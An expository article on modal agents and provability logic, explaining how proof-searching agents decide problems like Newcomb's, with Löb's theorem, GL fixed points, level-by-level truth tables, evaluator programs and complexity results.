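# Modal agents and modal universes: representing an agent's reasoning about its own actions in provability logic

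## An agent that can prove things about its own program

Modal agents and modal universes are idealised models of decision making from mathematical logic. The agent is a computer program, the world is a larger program that contains the agent, and the agent chooses an action by searching for proofs about what each action leads to. Both programs can be written as short formulas in provability logic, a small formal language for reasoning about what a mathematical theory can prove. One can then calculate exactly what the agent does and what it gets. A handful of programmers and mathematicians developed the subject between about 2010 and 2016, mostly in posts on web forums and in papers from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California. They wanted to know what it means for one action to be better than another when the world is deterministic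 and the agent is part of it.

### A program inside a program

Let the world be a program U() that takes no input and returns a number, the utility. U() calls A(), the agent, which also takes no input and returns an action. Nothing is random, and A() has the complete source code of both programs. In *What a reduction of “could” could look like*, the programmer Vladimir Slepnev (2010) posed decision theory as the task of writing A() so that U() returns as high a value as possible, for many different worlds and without knowing beforehand which one A() will face.

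His example is Newcomb's problem. An open box holds $1,000. A predictor has put $1,000,000 in a closed box if it foresaw that the agent would take the closed box alone, and nothing if it foresaw that the agent would take both. With action 1 for the closed box alone and action 2 for both, the world looks like this:

```
def U():
    closed = 1000000 if A() == 1 else 0    # the prediction
    if A() == 1:                           # the choice
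        return closed
    return closed + 1000
```

The predictor is simply an earlier call to the same program, so prediction and choice cannot come apart.

It seems odd to call this a decision. In an ordinary control problem, the outcome is a function of some variable, and one looks for the variable's best value. But as Vladimir Nesov observed in *Controlling Constant Programs* (2010), the agent here has to control a constant program. U() has no parameters, and its text already determines its output.

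The obvious way to find out what U() returns is to run it. The agent can't do that. U() calls A(), so if A() starts by running U(), that run calls A() again, which runs U() again, and no call ever returns. (And a run that did somehow finish would report one number, the result of the action the agent in fact takes. It would be silent on the alternatives.)

A cleverer agent might first replace each call to A() in the code with 1 and run the result, then do the same with 2. This works for the program above. But suppose the predictor uses its own reimplementation B(), whose text differs from A() but whose output is always the same. The edit then changes the second line but not the first, which calls B(). Whatever B() returns, the edited world pays $1,000 more for action 2 than for action 1, so the agent takes both boxes. B() also returns 2, so the agent gets only $1,000.

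This error has the same form as the reasoning in causal decision theory, the standard academic account, which evaluates an action by changing it while holding fixed everything the action does not cause. Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, object that such reasoning ignores logical constraints, such as the fact that two copies of one program must give the same answer even if neither causally influences the other. Evidential decision theory, the main rival, rates an action by the expected utility conditional on the agent's taking it. Its problem is that an accurate enough description of a deterministic world gives probability zero to every action but the actual one, and probabilities conditional on an event of probability zero are undefined.

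### Searching for proofs instead

Slepnev's answer was to have the agent reason about U() without running it. The agent looks for a proof of "if A() = a, then U() = u" for each action a and each utility u, and returns the action with the highest u among the sentences it has proved.

In Newcomb's problem the proofs are easy. If A() = 1, the closed box holds $1,000,000, the test on the next line succeeds, and U() returns 1,000,000. If A() = 2, the closed box is empty and U() returns 1,000. Neither proof requires analyzing A()'s code, so there is no regress. The agent compares the two numbers and returns 1. If the predictor runs B() instead, the agent still succeeds provided it can prove that A() and B() return the same value, and it doesn't need to be told where in the world its copies are.

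The "if … then" in these sentences is the material conditional, which is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false. This is sufficient for the action the agent takes. If the proof system proves only true sentences, then the agent makes the first part true by acting, and it gets the utility given in the second part. For the other action, the first part is false, so the conditional is true no matter what utility appears in the second part.

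The agent looks for provable conditionals because conditionals that are merely true can mislead it. A reader of Slepnev's 2010 post gave an example. Suppose the world pays 1,000 for action 1 and 5 for action 2, and an adviser tells the agent "if A() = 1, then U() = 1" and "if A() = 2, then U() = 5". The agent takes action 2 and gets 5. Both pieces of advice were true, but the first was true only because the agent believed it and so did not take action 1. Requiring proof removes most of this arbitrariness, but not all, since a proof that the agent does not take an action also proves every conditional that starts with that action. Such conditionals are called spurious counterfactuals, and much of the later work deals with them.

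The 2010 version of the agent examined all proofs up to some maximum length, so an ordinary computer could run it. But the programmer has to pick that length, and nothing in U() determines it. Slepnev (2011), in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, removed the limit by giving both programs access to a halting oracle, an idealised device that determines whether any given ordinary program eventually stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this for all programs, so the oracle is a well-defined mathematical fiction.

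The agent can use a halting oracle to find out whether a sentence has a proof. It writes a program that goes through all possible proofs in order and stops when it finds one of that sentence, then asks the oracle whether the program halts. The program halts if and only if a proof exists, so one question to the oracle replaces a search that might never end. If there are finitely many actions and outcomes, the agent needs only finitely many questions.

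There remains the matter of how A() can ask about A(). The sentence "if A() = 1, then U() = 1000000" has to refer to the full text of A(), and that text includes the sentence. Pasting the program into itself would never end. The way out is quining, after the philosopher W. V. Quine, and a one-line Python program shows the trick:

```
s = 's = %r; print(s %% s)'; print(s % s)
```

The program prints its own text without containing a full copy of itself. The string s is a template with a gap, and the program fills the gap with a quotation of the template. Kleene's recursion theorem generalises this to any computation, so a programmer can always write code as though the program had access to its own source.

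### Arithmetic that describes its own proofs

So far "proof" has meant proof in some unspecified system. The usual choice is Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard axiom system for the natural numbers. *Provability Logic* (Church, 2022) lists its basic axioms, which state that zero is not the successor of any number, that different numbers have different successors, and how to compute sums and products step by step. PA also includes induction: if zero has a property, and n + 1 has it whenever n does, then every number has it. PA has one induction axiom for each property that a formula of its language can express.

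PA is about numbers, but the agent needs theorems about programs and proofs, so Gödel numbering is used to encode both as numbers. Each symbol gets a code number, and a string of symbols becomes a product of prime powers, with the first symbol's code as the exponent of 2, the second's as the exponent of 3, the third's as the exponent of 5, and so on. If "0" has code 1 and "=" has code 2, the formula 0=0 becomes 2¹ × 3² × 5¹ = 90. Since a number has only one prime factorisation, the formula can be recovered from its number. Proofs are finite lists of formulas, so they get numbers in the same way, and so do programs. The claim "A() = 1" becomes a sentence of arithmetic, even if A calls the oracle, because arithmetic can also express that the oracle's answers are correct.

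Checking a proof is a mechanical matter of confirming that each line is an axiom or follows from earlier lines. PA can represent any such mechanical check, so there is a formula Prf(x, y) that holds exactly when x is the number of a proof of the formula with number y. The provability predicate Prov(y) is the formula "there is an x such that Prf(x, y)". Logicians write □φ, pronounced "box φ", for Prov applied to the number of φ, and PA ⊢ φ for the fact that PA proves φ.

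Three properties of the box do nearly all the work:

1. If PA ⊢ φ, then PA ⊢ □φ.
2. PA ⊢ □(φ → ψ) → (□φ → □ψ).
3. PA ⊢ □φ → □□φ.

The first property holds because a proof of φ is a number, and PA can verify by calculation that this number passes the check. The second holds because a proof of φ → ψ followed by a proof of φ yields a proof of ψ. The third is the first property proved inside PA, and its full proof takes about a dozen tedious pages.

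The list does not include □φ → φ, "if φ is provable, then φ". Anyone who trusts PA accepts every instance of this schema, but PA does not prove them all, for reasons explained below.

The diagonal lemma is the counterpart of quining for sentences. For any property F that arithmetic can express, there is a sentence ψ such that PA proves ψ equivalent to "the number of ψ has property F". The construction again applies a recipe to itself. Let d be the function that takes the number of any formula H(x) and returns the number of the sentence formed by replacing x with H's own number. Let G(x) be the formula "d(x) has property F", and let ψ be G applied to its own number. Then ψ states that d(number of G) has property F, and d(number of G) is the number of ψ.

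The last step is to use modal formulas in place of arithmetic where possible. A modal formula is built from propositional variables, the constants ⊤ (true) and ⊥ (false), the usual connectives, and the box □. A formula without variables is called closed, and it translates into a definite sentence of arithmetic. The translation replaces ⊥ with a refutable equation such as 0 = 1 and ⊤ with the negation of that equation, keeps the connectives, and, working from the inside out, replaces each □φ with Prov applied to the number of φ's translation. So □⊥ becomes "PA proves 0 = 1", in other words "PA is inconsistent", and ¬□⊥ becomes "PA is consistent". Every closed formula is therefore true or false of the natural numbers. A formula with variables is a scheme that yields a sentence of arithmetic for each choice of sentences to substitute for the variables.

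### Löb's theorem and Gödel's second theorem

In 1952 Leon Henkin asked whether a sentence that asserts its own provability is provable. A version of his question applies to agents. Let A() return 1 if PA proves "A() = 1", and return 2 otherwise. Both answers look coherent. If there is a proof, the agent returns 1, which makes the proved statement true. If there is no proof, it returns 2, which also seems to involve no contradiction.

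Martin Löb's 1955 theorem rules out the second possibility. It states that if PA ⊢ □φ → φ, then PA ⊢ φ. PA can prove from the agent's program that if PA proves A() = 1, then A() = 1. By Löb's theorem, PA therefore proves A() = 1, so the oracle reports the proof and the agent returns 1.

The proof needs only the diagonal lemma and the three properties above. It follows the pattern of an old paradox, which the textbook chapter *The Unprovability of Consistency* illustrates with the sentence "if this sentence is true, Santa Claus exists". If we assume that the sentence is true, it follows that Santa Claus exists. But deducing this from the assumption proves the sentence, so Santa Claus exists. Löb's argument replaces "true" with "provable". Suppose that PA ⊢ □φ → φ.

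1. By the diagonal lemma there is a sentence S with PA ⊢ S ↔ (□S → φ).
2. Properties 1 and 2, applied to the left-to-right half, give PA ⊢ □S → □(□S → φ), and property 2 again gives PA ⊢ □S → (□□S → □φ).
3. Property 3 gives PA ⊢ □S → □□S, so PA ⊢ □S → □φ.
4. With the assumption □φ → φ, this becomes PA ⊢ □S → φ.
5. By line 1 that is equivalent to S, so PA ⊢ S, and property 1 gives PA ⊢ □S.
6. Lines 4 and 5 together give PA ⊢ φ.

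So PA proves "if φ is provable, then φ" only for those φ that it proves anyway. Church calls such theories "maximally modest".

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem (1931) predates Löb's theorem but follows directly from it. It states that if PA is consistent, PA does not prove its own consistency. The consistency sentence ¬□⊥ is equivalent to □⊥ → ⊥. If PA proved that, Löb's theorem would give PA ⊢ ⊥, and PA would be inconsistent.

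As a result, PA, if consistent, cannot prove of any sentence that it is unprovable. An inconsistent theory proves everything, so PA ⊢ □⊥ → □φ for every φ, and hence PA ⊢ ¬□φ → ¬□⊥. A proof in PA that some sentence is unprovable would therefore yield a proof in PA that PA is consistent. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) gives the simple example of a program that always defects. PA proves that the program defects but does not prove that there is no proof of its cooperating, although PA with the extra axiom ¬□⊥ does. So when an agent's program contains the instruction "if no proof turns up, do this", PA cannot in general prove that the agent will reach that instruction.

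This limitation is sometimes useful. Slepnev's 2011 agent has an extra rule: if PA proves that the agent will not take some action, the agent immediately takes it. If PA proves only true statements, no such proof can exist, so PA cannot prove which of the two actions the agent takes in Newcomb's problem. Someone reasoning outside PA who assumes that PA is sound can prove that the agent takes only the closed box. The world is still deterministic, but its determinism is, in Slepnev's words, "just out of the formal system's reach", so the agent can compare the action it doesn't take with the one it does.

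### The logic GL

One could go on deriving such facts in PA case by case. Provability logic, or GL (for Gödel and Löb), collects them in a system small enough to memorise. Its axioms are the tautologies of propositional logic and all formulas of two further forms:

- □(A → B) → (□A → □B)
- □(□A → A) → □A

GL has two rules: from A and A → B, infer B; and from A, infer □A. The second axiom form is Löb's theorem written as a formula. Substituting ⊥ for A gives □¬□⊥ → □⊥, which means that if PA proves its own consistency, PA is inconsistent. Property 3, □A → □□A, is not listed as an axiom because it can be derived in GL.

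Two results tie GL to arithmetic. Soundness is the statement that if GL proves a formula, PA proves every instance of it. This goes by checking the axioms and rules one at a time, and only Löb's axiom takes any thought. Call an instance of it L, so that L is □(□φ → φ) → □φ. Reason in PA and assume both □L and □(□φ → φ). Property 3 turns the second assumption into □□(□φ → φ), which with □L gives □□φ, and □□φ with □(□φ → φ) gives □φ. So PA ⊢ □L → L, and by Löb's theorem PA ⊢ L. (Löb's theorem proves its own formalisation, which is rather pleasing.)

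The converse is much harder, and Robert Solovay proved it in 1976: if PA proves every instance of a modal formula, GL proves the formula. Together, for a formula φ with variables p₁, …, pₙ,

GL ⊢ φ(p₁, …, pₙ) if and only if PA ⊢ φ(ψ₁, …, ψₙ) for all sentences ψ₁, …, ψₙ of arithmetic.

GL does not prove □p → p, because PA does not prove every instance of it. Substituting ⊥ for p gives the consistency of PA, which PA cannot prove. A closed formula has only one instance, so GL proves the formula exactly when PA proves that instance. Some true closed formulas, such as ¬□⊥, are still not theorems of GL.

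This lets one show that something is a theorem of GL by arguing informally about PA, and vice versa. An algorithm can also decide whether GL proves a given formula, which no algorithm can do for PA, so Barasz and colleagues could use a computer program to check their results about particular agents.

### From the oracle to modal formulas

Slepnev presented his oracle model in December 2011 as a formal version of Wei Dai's updateless decision theory (UDT). Under UDT, an agent chooses a policy, which is a rule from observations to actions, and sticks to it whatever it then observes. It chooses the policy that has the best consequences given that every copy and every prediction of the agent follows the same policy. In the models here the agent observes nothing, so a policy is just an action, and only UDT's treatment of copies and predictions still applies.

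Provability logic entered this work in January 2014 with a paper by Barasz and colleagues, which used modal formulas to describe two programs that play the Prisoner's Dilemma and can read each other's source code. Simulating the opponent leads to the same regress as simulating the world, and proof search avoids it in both cases. Löb's theorem explains why two programs end up cooperating if each cooperates when it can prove that the other does. In an introduction to the theorem written for MIRI the next year, and quoted in MIRI's *New report*, Patrick LaVictoire said that the theorem comes up so often because it illustrates the basic self-reference of an algorithm that treats its own output as part of the universe.

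The two lines of work came together later in 2014, when Slepnev (2014), in *Using modal fixed points to formalize logical causality*, rewrote the oracle agent in provability logic. In a comment on the post, Benja Fallenstein proposed general definitions of a decision problem and a decision theory. Her definitions are deliberately asymmetric, in that the formulas for the world may mention the agent's action anywhere, while the formulas for the agent may mention actions and outcomes only inside boxes. This syntactic rule reflects the regress described at the start, because it lets the world run the agent but lets the agent only prove things about the world.

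In the smallest example the world returns 10 if A() = 1 and 5 otherwise, and the agent returns 1 exactly if PA proves "if A() = 1, then U() = 10". Write a for "A() = 1" and u for "U() = 10". Reading the two programs gives two equivalences, both provable in PA:

u ↔ a

a ↔ □(a → u)

The second line defines a in terms of itself. A theorem of provability logic guarantees that such a definition, in which a appears only inside boxes, has a solution (a fixed point) and essentially only one. Here the solution follows directly from the two lines. By the first line, PA proves a → u, so PA proves □(a → u), and by the second line PA proves a. The agent therefore takes action 1 and gets 10.

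## Self-referential sentences and how to calculate their truth value

The equivalence a ↔ □(a → u) has essentially one solution because a appears only inside a box. Some other circular definitions have several solutions or none, and an agent defined by one of those has no definite action.

### Which circular definitions have a solution

The definition p ↔ ¬p has no solution, because no sentence is provably equivalent to its own negation unless the theory is inconsistent. The definition p ↔ p doesn't single out a sentence, because every sentence solves it. The first corresponds to an agent programmed to run itself and return the opposite answer, and the second to an agent programmed to run itself and return the same answer, but neither agent ever returns anything.

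Putting a box in front of the p on the right removes both problems. The definition p ↔ ¬□p gives Gödel's sentence, which asserts its own unprovability, and p ↔ □p gives Henkin's. The corresponding programs use the halting oracle to check whether there is a proof about their output, rather than running themselves, and the oracle always returns an answer.

A formula F(p) is *modalized* in p if every occurrence of p in it lies inside a box. So □(p → q) ∧ ¬□□p is modalized in p, and p → □p is not, because of its first p. Dick de Jongh and Giovanni Sambin independently proved the fixed point theorem in 1975. It states that if F(p, q₁, …, qₙ) is modalized in p, then there is a formula A(q₁, …, qₙ), in which p does not occur, such that

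GL ⊢ A ↔ F(A, q₁, …, qₙ).

A is then a fixed point of F. The q's are parameters, and if there are none, A is a closed formula. So an ordinary definition replaces the circular one. Rineke Verbrugge writes in *Provability Logic*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that self-reference "is not really necessary".

The solution is also unique up to provable equivalence, meaning that if B is another fixed point of F, then GL ⊢ A ↔ B. Uniqueness can't be stronger than this, because A ∧ ⊤ is a fixed point whenever A is. Barasz and colleagues use a version that also covers sentences of arithmetic, since "A() = 1" is a long arithmetic sentence produced by quining, not a formula of GL. If φ and φ′ are any two sentences of arithmetic with PA ⊢ φ ↔ F(φ) and PA ⊢ φ′ ↔ F(φ′), then PA ⊢ φ ↔ φ′. So the modal fixed point gives the program's action however the agent was written, as long as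 PA proves that the program satisfies the equivalence.

The proof of uniqueness also uses Löb's theorem, and *A Program to Compute Gödel-Löb Fixpoints* (Fitting, 1995) gives it inside GL. We reason in PA and suppose that φ ↔ φ′ is provable. Then φ and φ′ are interchangeable inside boxes. Since F's argument occurs only inside boxes, F(φ) ↔ F(φ′), and therefore φ ↔ φ′. So PA ⊢ □(φ ↔ φ′) → (φ ↔ φ′), and Löb's theorem gives PA ⊢ φ ↔ φ′. The argument would fail if p occurred outside every box, because exchanging φ for φ′ there would require φ ↔ φ′ itself, not just its provability.

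A related rule lets us simplify formulas piece by piece. If GL ⊢ A ↔ B, then replacing A with B anywhere in a formula, even inside boxes, yields a provably equivalent formula. It isn't enough for A and B to have the same truth value. For example, ⊤ and ¬□⊥ are both true, but □⊤ is true while □¬□⊥ is false, because PA does not prove its own consistency.

An agent with several actions needs several definitions, p₁ ↔ F₁(p₁, …, pₘ) up to pₘ ↔ Fₘ(p₁, …, pₘ). If every Fᵢ is modalized in every pⱼ, there are again fixed points A₁, …, Aₘ, unique up to provable equivalence. Arbital's online encyclopedia article *Fixed point theorem of provability logic* proves this as one solves simultaneous linear equations, by solving for p₁ with the other variables as parameters, substituting the result into the remaining definitions, and continuing with p₂. The elimination can always continue because the solution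 for p₁ is itself modalized in any parameter in which F₁ was.

The formula that defines the universe in a decision problem is often not modalized. In u ↔ a, for example, a is not inside a box. This is not a problem, because we can first substitute a for u in the agent's definition, a ↔ □(a → u). This gives a ↔ □(a → a), which is modalized.

### Slepnev's four cases

Slepnev began *Using modal fixed points to formalize logical causality* with the definition

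a ↔ □(a → o),

where a is "the agent acts" and o is "the good outcome happens". The agent acts if PA proves that acting implies the good outcome, and otherwise it does nothing. He then tried four choices of o.

- **o = ⊤.** The good outcome happens regardless. The formula a → ⊤ is a tautology, so PA proves it, and a = ⊤.
- **o = ⊥.** The good outcome is impossible. The formula a → ⊥ amounts to ¬a, so the definition becomes a ↔ □¬a, and its solution is □⊥. To check this, substitute □⊥ for a and confirm that □⊥ ↔ □¬□⊥. From left to right, an inconsistent PA proves everything, including ¬□⊥. From right to left, it is Gödel's second theorem in its modal form.
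- **o = a.** The good outcome happens if the agent acts. This is the earlier example with u ↔ a, and again a = ⊤.
- **o = ¬a.** The good outcome happens if the agent does nothing. The formula a → ¬a is equivalent to ¬a, so the definition is again a ↔ □¬a, and a = □⊥.

PA is consistent, so □⊥ is false and the agent does nothing when o is ⊥ or ¬a. It gets the good outcome in every case except o = ⊥, where no agent could. When o = ¬a, the outcome is equivalent to ¬□⊥, the consistency of PA, so the agent gets the good outcome but PA cannot prove that it does.

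All four answers come from one formula. If o is left as a parameter, the fixed point of □(a → o) is □o. This requires □o ↔ □(□o → o). The left-to-right direction is trivial, since a proof of o gives a proof of any implication whose conclusion is o, and the converse is Löb's axiom. So an agent that looks for a proof of "if I act, then o" acts exactly when PA proves o itself. The agent's action can still affect whether o is provable, because o usually depends on a. For example, if o = a, the formula a ↔ □o becomes Henkin's a ↔ □a, whose solution is ⊤, so o is provable because the agent's action is provable.

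Arbital gives a recipe for calculating fixed points such as □o instead of guessing them. The recipe is shortest when the variable occurs inside a single outermost box. Then F(p) has the form B(□D(p)), where B is whatever surrounds the box and D is whatever the box contains. Let T = B(⊤), which is F(p) with ⊤ in place of the whole boxed part. The fixed point is A = B(□D(T)). For □(a → o), nothing surrounds the box, so T = ⊤ and A = □(⊤ → o), which simplifies to □o. For Gödel's ¬□p, T = ¬⊤ = ⊥ and A = ¬□⊥, so Gödel's sentence is equivalent to the consistency of PA.

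To see why the recipe works, let S be □D(T), so that A is B(S). It suffices to show that S ↔ □D(A), because then A is equivalent to B(□D(A)), which is F(A).

1. Given S, the formulas A and T are equivalent, since A is B(S) and T is B(⊤). S is a boxed formula, so it also implies its own provability, and the equivalence of A and T is then provable too. So S implies both D(A) ↔ D(T) and □D(A) ↔ □D(T).
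2. Since S is □D(T), this gives S → □D(A).
3. For the other direction, assume □D(A). By line 1, PA also proves S → (D(A) ↔ D(T)). Together these make S → D(T) provable, and S → D(T) is the formula □D(T) → D(T). Löb's axiom yields □D(T), which is S.

With k boxes, one replaces each box in turn by ⊤, finds the fixed points H₁, …, Hₖ of the k resulting simpler formulas, and takes A = B(□D₁(H₁), …, □Dₖ(Hₖ)). Each additional box roughly doubles the number of simpler formulas to solve, so this soon becomes tedious by hand. There is a much quicker method for definitions without parameters.

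### Calculating level by level

A closed formula can be evaluated in a table whose rows are the levels 0, 1, 2 and so on. ⊥ is false at every level. The connectives work as usual within a row. □φ is true at level n if φ is true at every lower level.

Level 0 has no levels below it, so every boxed formula holds there, even □⊥. At level 1, □⊥ is false, because ⊥ is false at level 0. The formula □□⊥ holds at levels 0 and 1 and fails from level 2 on. In general, □ⁿ⊥, which is ⊥ with n boxes in front of it, holds at levels 0 to n − 1 and nowhere else.

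The same procedure solves circular definitions. If p ↔ F(p) and F is modalized in p, the value of F(p) at any level depends only on the values of p at lower levels, so one can fill in the rows from the top. Gödel's sentence p ↔ ¬□p comes out as follows:

| Level | □p | p, i.e. ¬□p |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | true | false |
| 1 | false | true |
| 2 | false | true |
| 3 | false | true |

The sentence p is false at level 0 and true afterwards. The formula ¬□⊥ has the same column, so p = ¬□⊥, which agrees with the recipe. For Henkin's p ↔ □p, every row is true, so p = ⊤. Without a box, the method can fail. For p ↔ ¬p, no entry is possible even in the top row, and for p ↔ p, either entry is possible in every row.

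We can read a formula off its column because GL proves a closed formula if and only if the formula holds at every level. So two closed formulas with the same column are provably equivalent.

Everything GL proves holds at every level. The tautologies and the distribution axiom hold at every level, and the two rules preserve this property. For Löb's axiom, suppose that □(□φ → φ) holds at level n but □φ does not. Then φ fails at some level below n. At the lowest level where φ fails, □φ holds because φ holds at all levels below it. Hence □φ → φ fails at a level below n, which contradicts the supposition that □(□φ → φ) holds at n.

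For the converse, we start with Boolean combinations of □⊥, □□⊥, □□□⊥ and so on, meaning formulas built from these using only "and", "or" and "not". GL proves ⊥ → □⊥, and adding boxes to both sides gives □⊥ → □□⊥, □□⊥ → □□□⊥ and so on. The only assignments of truth values that satisfy all these implications are those at the levels. A Boolean combination that holds at every level therefore follows from these implications by propositional logic.

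It remains to show that every closed formula is equivalent to such a combination. Working from the innermost boxes outwards, one only needs to know how to simplify □C when C is already a Boolean combination. If C holds at every level, GL proves C, and □C is equivalent to ⊤. Otherwise let m be the lowest level at which C fails. Then □C is equivalent to □ᵐ⁺¹⊥:

- C holds at all levels below m, so GL proves □ᵐ⊥ → C. Adding a box on both sides gives □ᵐ⁺¹⊥ → □C.
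- C fails at level m, which is the only level where □ᵐ⁺¹⊥ holds and □ᵐ⊥ does not. So GL proves C → (□ᵐ⁺¹⊥ → □ᵐ⊥). Adding a box on both sides gives □C → □(□ᵐ⁺¹⊥ → □ᵐ⊥), and Löb's axiom turns the right-hand side into □ᵐ⁺¹⊥.

This normal form also explains why the columns stop changing. A closed formula is finite, so its normal form contains □ⁿ⊥ only up to some largest n. From level n on, all these pieces are false, and the value of the formula stays the same. In reality they are false too. PA proves only true sentences, so it does not prove 0 = 1, it does not prove that it proves 0 = 1, and so on. The value on which a closed formula settles is therefore its actual truth value. (No single level matches reality, since at each level n the false sentence □ⁿ⁺¹⊥ holds. The right values for all closed formulas at once appear only in the limit.)

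The truth values for a set of definitions with N boxes in total settle by level N, so the calculation can stop there. Every boxed formula is true at level 0 and stays false once it becomes false, so its column changes at most once. If no boxed formula changes from one row to the next, all later rows are the same, because each row depends only on the values in the row before, including those of the boxed formulas.

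### Two worked examples

Let a be an agent that acts unless PA proves that b acts, and let b be an agent that acts if PA proves that a acts:

a ↔ ¬□b

b ↔ □a

| Level | □a | □b | a, i.e. ¬□b | b, i.e. □a |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | true | true | false | true |
| 1 | false | true | false | false |
| 2 | false | false | true | false |
| 3 | false | false | true | false |

There are two boxes, and the truth values stay the same from level 2 onward. Agent a's column is false at levels 0 and 1 and true afterwards, so a = ¬□□⊥. Agent b's column is true only at level 0, so b = □⊥. In reality, a acts and b does not.

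b does not act even though a does, because b acts only if it finds a proof that a acts, and PA has no such proof. PA proves only the closed formulas that hold at every level, and a fails at levels 0 and 1. The stronger theory PA+n adds the axiom ¬□ⁿ⊥, which rules out levels 0 to n − 1, so it proves a closed formula exactly when the formula holds from level n on. PA+2 therefore proves that a acts, but PA+1 does not.

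Arbital's *Modal combat*, an article about programs that play the Prisoner's Dilemma, uses this same pair as an example. It derives the formula ¬[□⊥ ∨ (□□⊥ ∧ ¬□⊥)] for a, which simplifies to ¬□□⊥, but mistakenly calls it "arithmetically false". The formula is true, and b's is false. The article still correctly concludes that b does not cooperate.

A column can change more than once before it settles. Fitting gives the example p ↔ (□p → □¬p), where p is true unless PA proves p without also proving ¬p:

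| Level | □p | □¬p | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | true | true | true |
| 1 | true | false | false |
| 2 | false | false | true |
| 3 | false | false | true |

Here p is true at level 0, false at level 1, and true from level 2 on. The formula □⊥ covers level 0 and ¬□□⊥ covers levels 2 and up, so p = □⊥ ∨ ¬□□⊥. The calculation has to continue until the boxed columns stop changing, which happens at level 2. Someone who stopped at level 1 would have wrongly concluded that p is false.

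### Programs that do the calculation

Filling in such tables is a job for a computer. Mihály Barasz and Marcello Herreshoff wrote an evaluator in the programming language Haskell that works out how two agents defined by modal formulas act towards each other. Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares later extended it to modal UDT, the decision theory that goes through the outcomes from best to worst and takes the first action it can prove to imply the outcome at hand. With more descriptive variable names and without the line that declares the types, their whole definition reads:

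```
udt level univ dflt = modalProgram dflt $
  mFor $ \outcome ->
    mFor $ \action ->
      mIf (boxk level (Var action %> univ outcome))
          (mReturn action)
```

The two `mFor` lines are nested loops. The outer loop goes through the outcomes from best to worst, and the inner loop goes through the actions in a fixed order. `Var action` is the variable for "the agent takes this action", `univ outcome` is the universe's formula for "this outcome happens", and `%>` is the conditional. `boxk level` stands for provability in PA+n, where n is the value of `level`. If the conditional is provable, the agent returns the action. If it finds no such proof for any outcome and action, it returns the default action `dflt`.

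Running this program builds one modal formula for each action. It doesn't search for proofs, although it looks as if it does. The formula for a non-default action is true if a test for that action succeeds after every earlier test has failed, and the formula for the default action is also true if all tests fail. Every test is a boxed formula, so the action variables occur only inside boxes and the fixed point theorem applies. The evaluator then combines these formulas with the universe's formulas and calculates the truth values level by level. This replaces an unbounded search through the theorems of PA, which would need a halting oracle, with a finite table.

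The evaluator soon helped Fallenstein and Soares find an error in a whiteboard proof about a version of Newcomb's problem with a proof-searching predictor. Its output contradicted their result, so they rechecked the proof.

The tables give only closed solutions. Fitting had written a program in the logic programming language Prolog that also handles parameters. It relies on Craig interpolation, a property that GL shares with ordinary propositional logic: if X → Y is a theorem, there is a formula I, containing only variables that X and Y have in common, such that X → I and I → Y are theorems. Let q be a new variable. Then

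[p ∧ F(p) ∧ □(F(p) ↔ p)] → [□(F(q) ↔ q) → (F(q) ∨ q)]

is a theorem of GL, because of the uniqueness of fixed points. The variable p occurs only on the left and q only on the right, so the interpolant contains neither, and it turns out to be the fixed point of F. The program looks for a proof of the long formula and assembles the interpolant from the steps of the proof. Earlier authors had called the method too complex to carry out in practice. Fitting found it reasonably efficient as long as the formulas were not too complicated.

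These programs are only as trustworthy as their code. Maggesi and Perini Brogi (2022), in *Mechanising Gödel-Löb provability logic in HOL Light*, had a computer check the theory itself. HOL Light is a proof assistant, a program that accepts a theorem only if every step follows by one of ten built-in rules (Perini Brogi 2023, *Theorem provers within theorem provers*).

Their main theorem concerns possible-worlds models, of which the levels are a special case. Such a model consists of worlds and a relation that determines which worlds are accessible from which, and □φ holds at a world if φ holds at every world accessible from it. The theorem states that GL proves a formula if and only if the formula is true in all finite models in which the relation is transitive and no world is accessible from itself. Krister Segerberg proved in 1971 that GL is complete in this sense, but textbook proofs only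 sketch many of the steps that a proof assistant needs in full.

The usual way to prove such a theorem is to build a single large model out of all the consistent sets of formulas. Bilotta, Maggesi and Perini Brogi (2025) mention GL as a notorious exception. For example, any finite number of the formulas ¬□⊥, ¬□□⊥, ¬□□□⊥ and so on hold together at some level, but no world in a finite model satisfies them all. Maggesi and Perini Brogi therefore adapted a proof by the logician George Boolos that builds a separate finite model for each formula.

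They also wrote a decision procedure, which tries to show that a given formula holds at an arbitrary world x. To prove □A at x, it introduces a new world y accessible from x and tries to prove A there, where it can assume □A. This is the same trick as going to the lowest level where a formula fails. If the search succeeds, HOL Light produces a theorem stating that GL proves the formula. If the search fails, the procedure extracts a model in which the formula is false.

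### How much work it takes

Deciding whether GL proves an arbitrary formula is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of problems solvable with memory that grows at most polynomially with the length of the input, although the time may grow exponentially. A PSPACE-complete problem is at least as hard as every other problem in the class, and most complexity theorists believe that no polynomial-time algorithm solves one. However, the evaluator needs only polynomial time to work out what modal agents do.

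Pakhomov (2013), in *On the complexity of the closed fragment of Japaridze's provability logic*, reports that GL is PSPACE-complete even for formulas with a single variable, but that a polynomial-time algorithm decides closed formulas, which have no variables. An agent's definition does contain variables, but the definitions of the agent and its world together fix the value of every variable, so the remaining question is about closed formulas.

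Variables make the problem hard because their values can differ between worlds that otherwise look alike. Consider

□(□p ∧ p → q) ∨ □(□q ∧ q → p).

This formula holds at every level, whatever the values of p and q there. If it failed at level n, there would be a level i below n where p and □p hold but q does not, and a level j below n where q and □q hold but p does not. These can't be the same level. If i is lower than j, then □q at j requires q at i, and if j is lower than i, then □p at i requires p at j. Either way there is a contradiction.

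GL nevertheless does not prove the formula. In a model where two worlds are accessible from a third but not from each other, let p hold only at one of the two and q only at the other. Both halves of the formula then fail at the third world. An algorithm that decides formulas with variables has to consider branching models like this, and there can be exponentially many branches to examine.

The truth value of a closed formula (one without variables) at a world depends only on the world's level, which is the length of the longest chain of worlds leading down from it. A world from which no other world is accessible has level 0. Branching therefore makes no difference, and a single chain with one world per level can represent all finite models. The truth table has one row per level and one column per subformula. If the definitions contain N boxes, rows 0 to N are enough, so the number of entries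 grows at most with the square of the definitions' total length.

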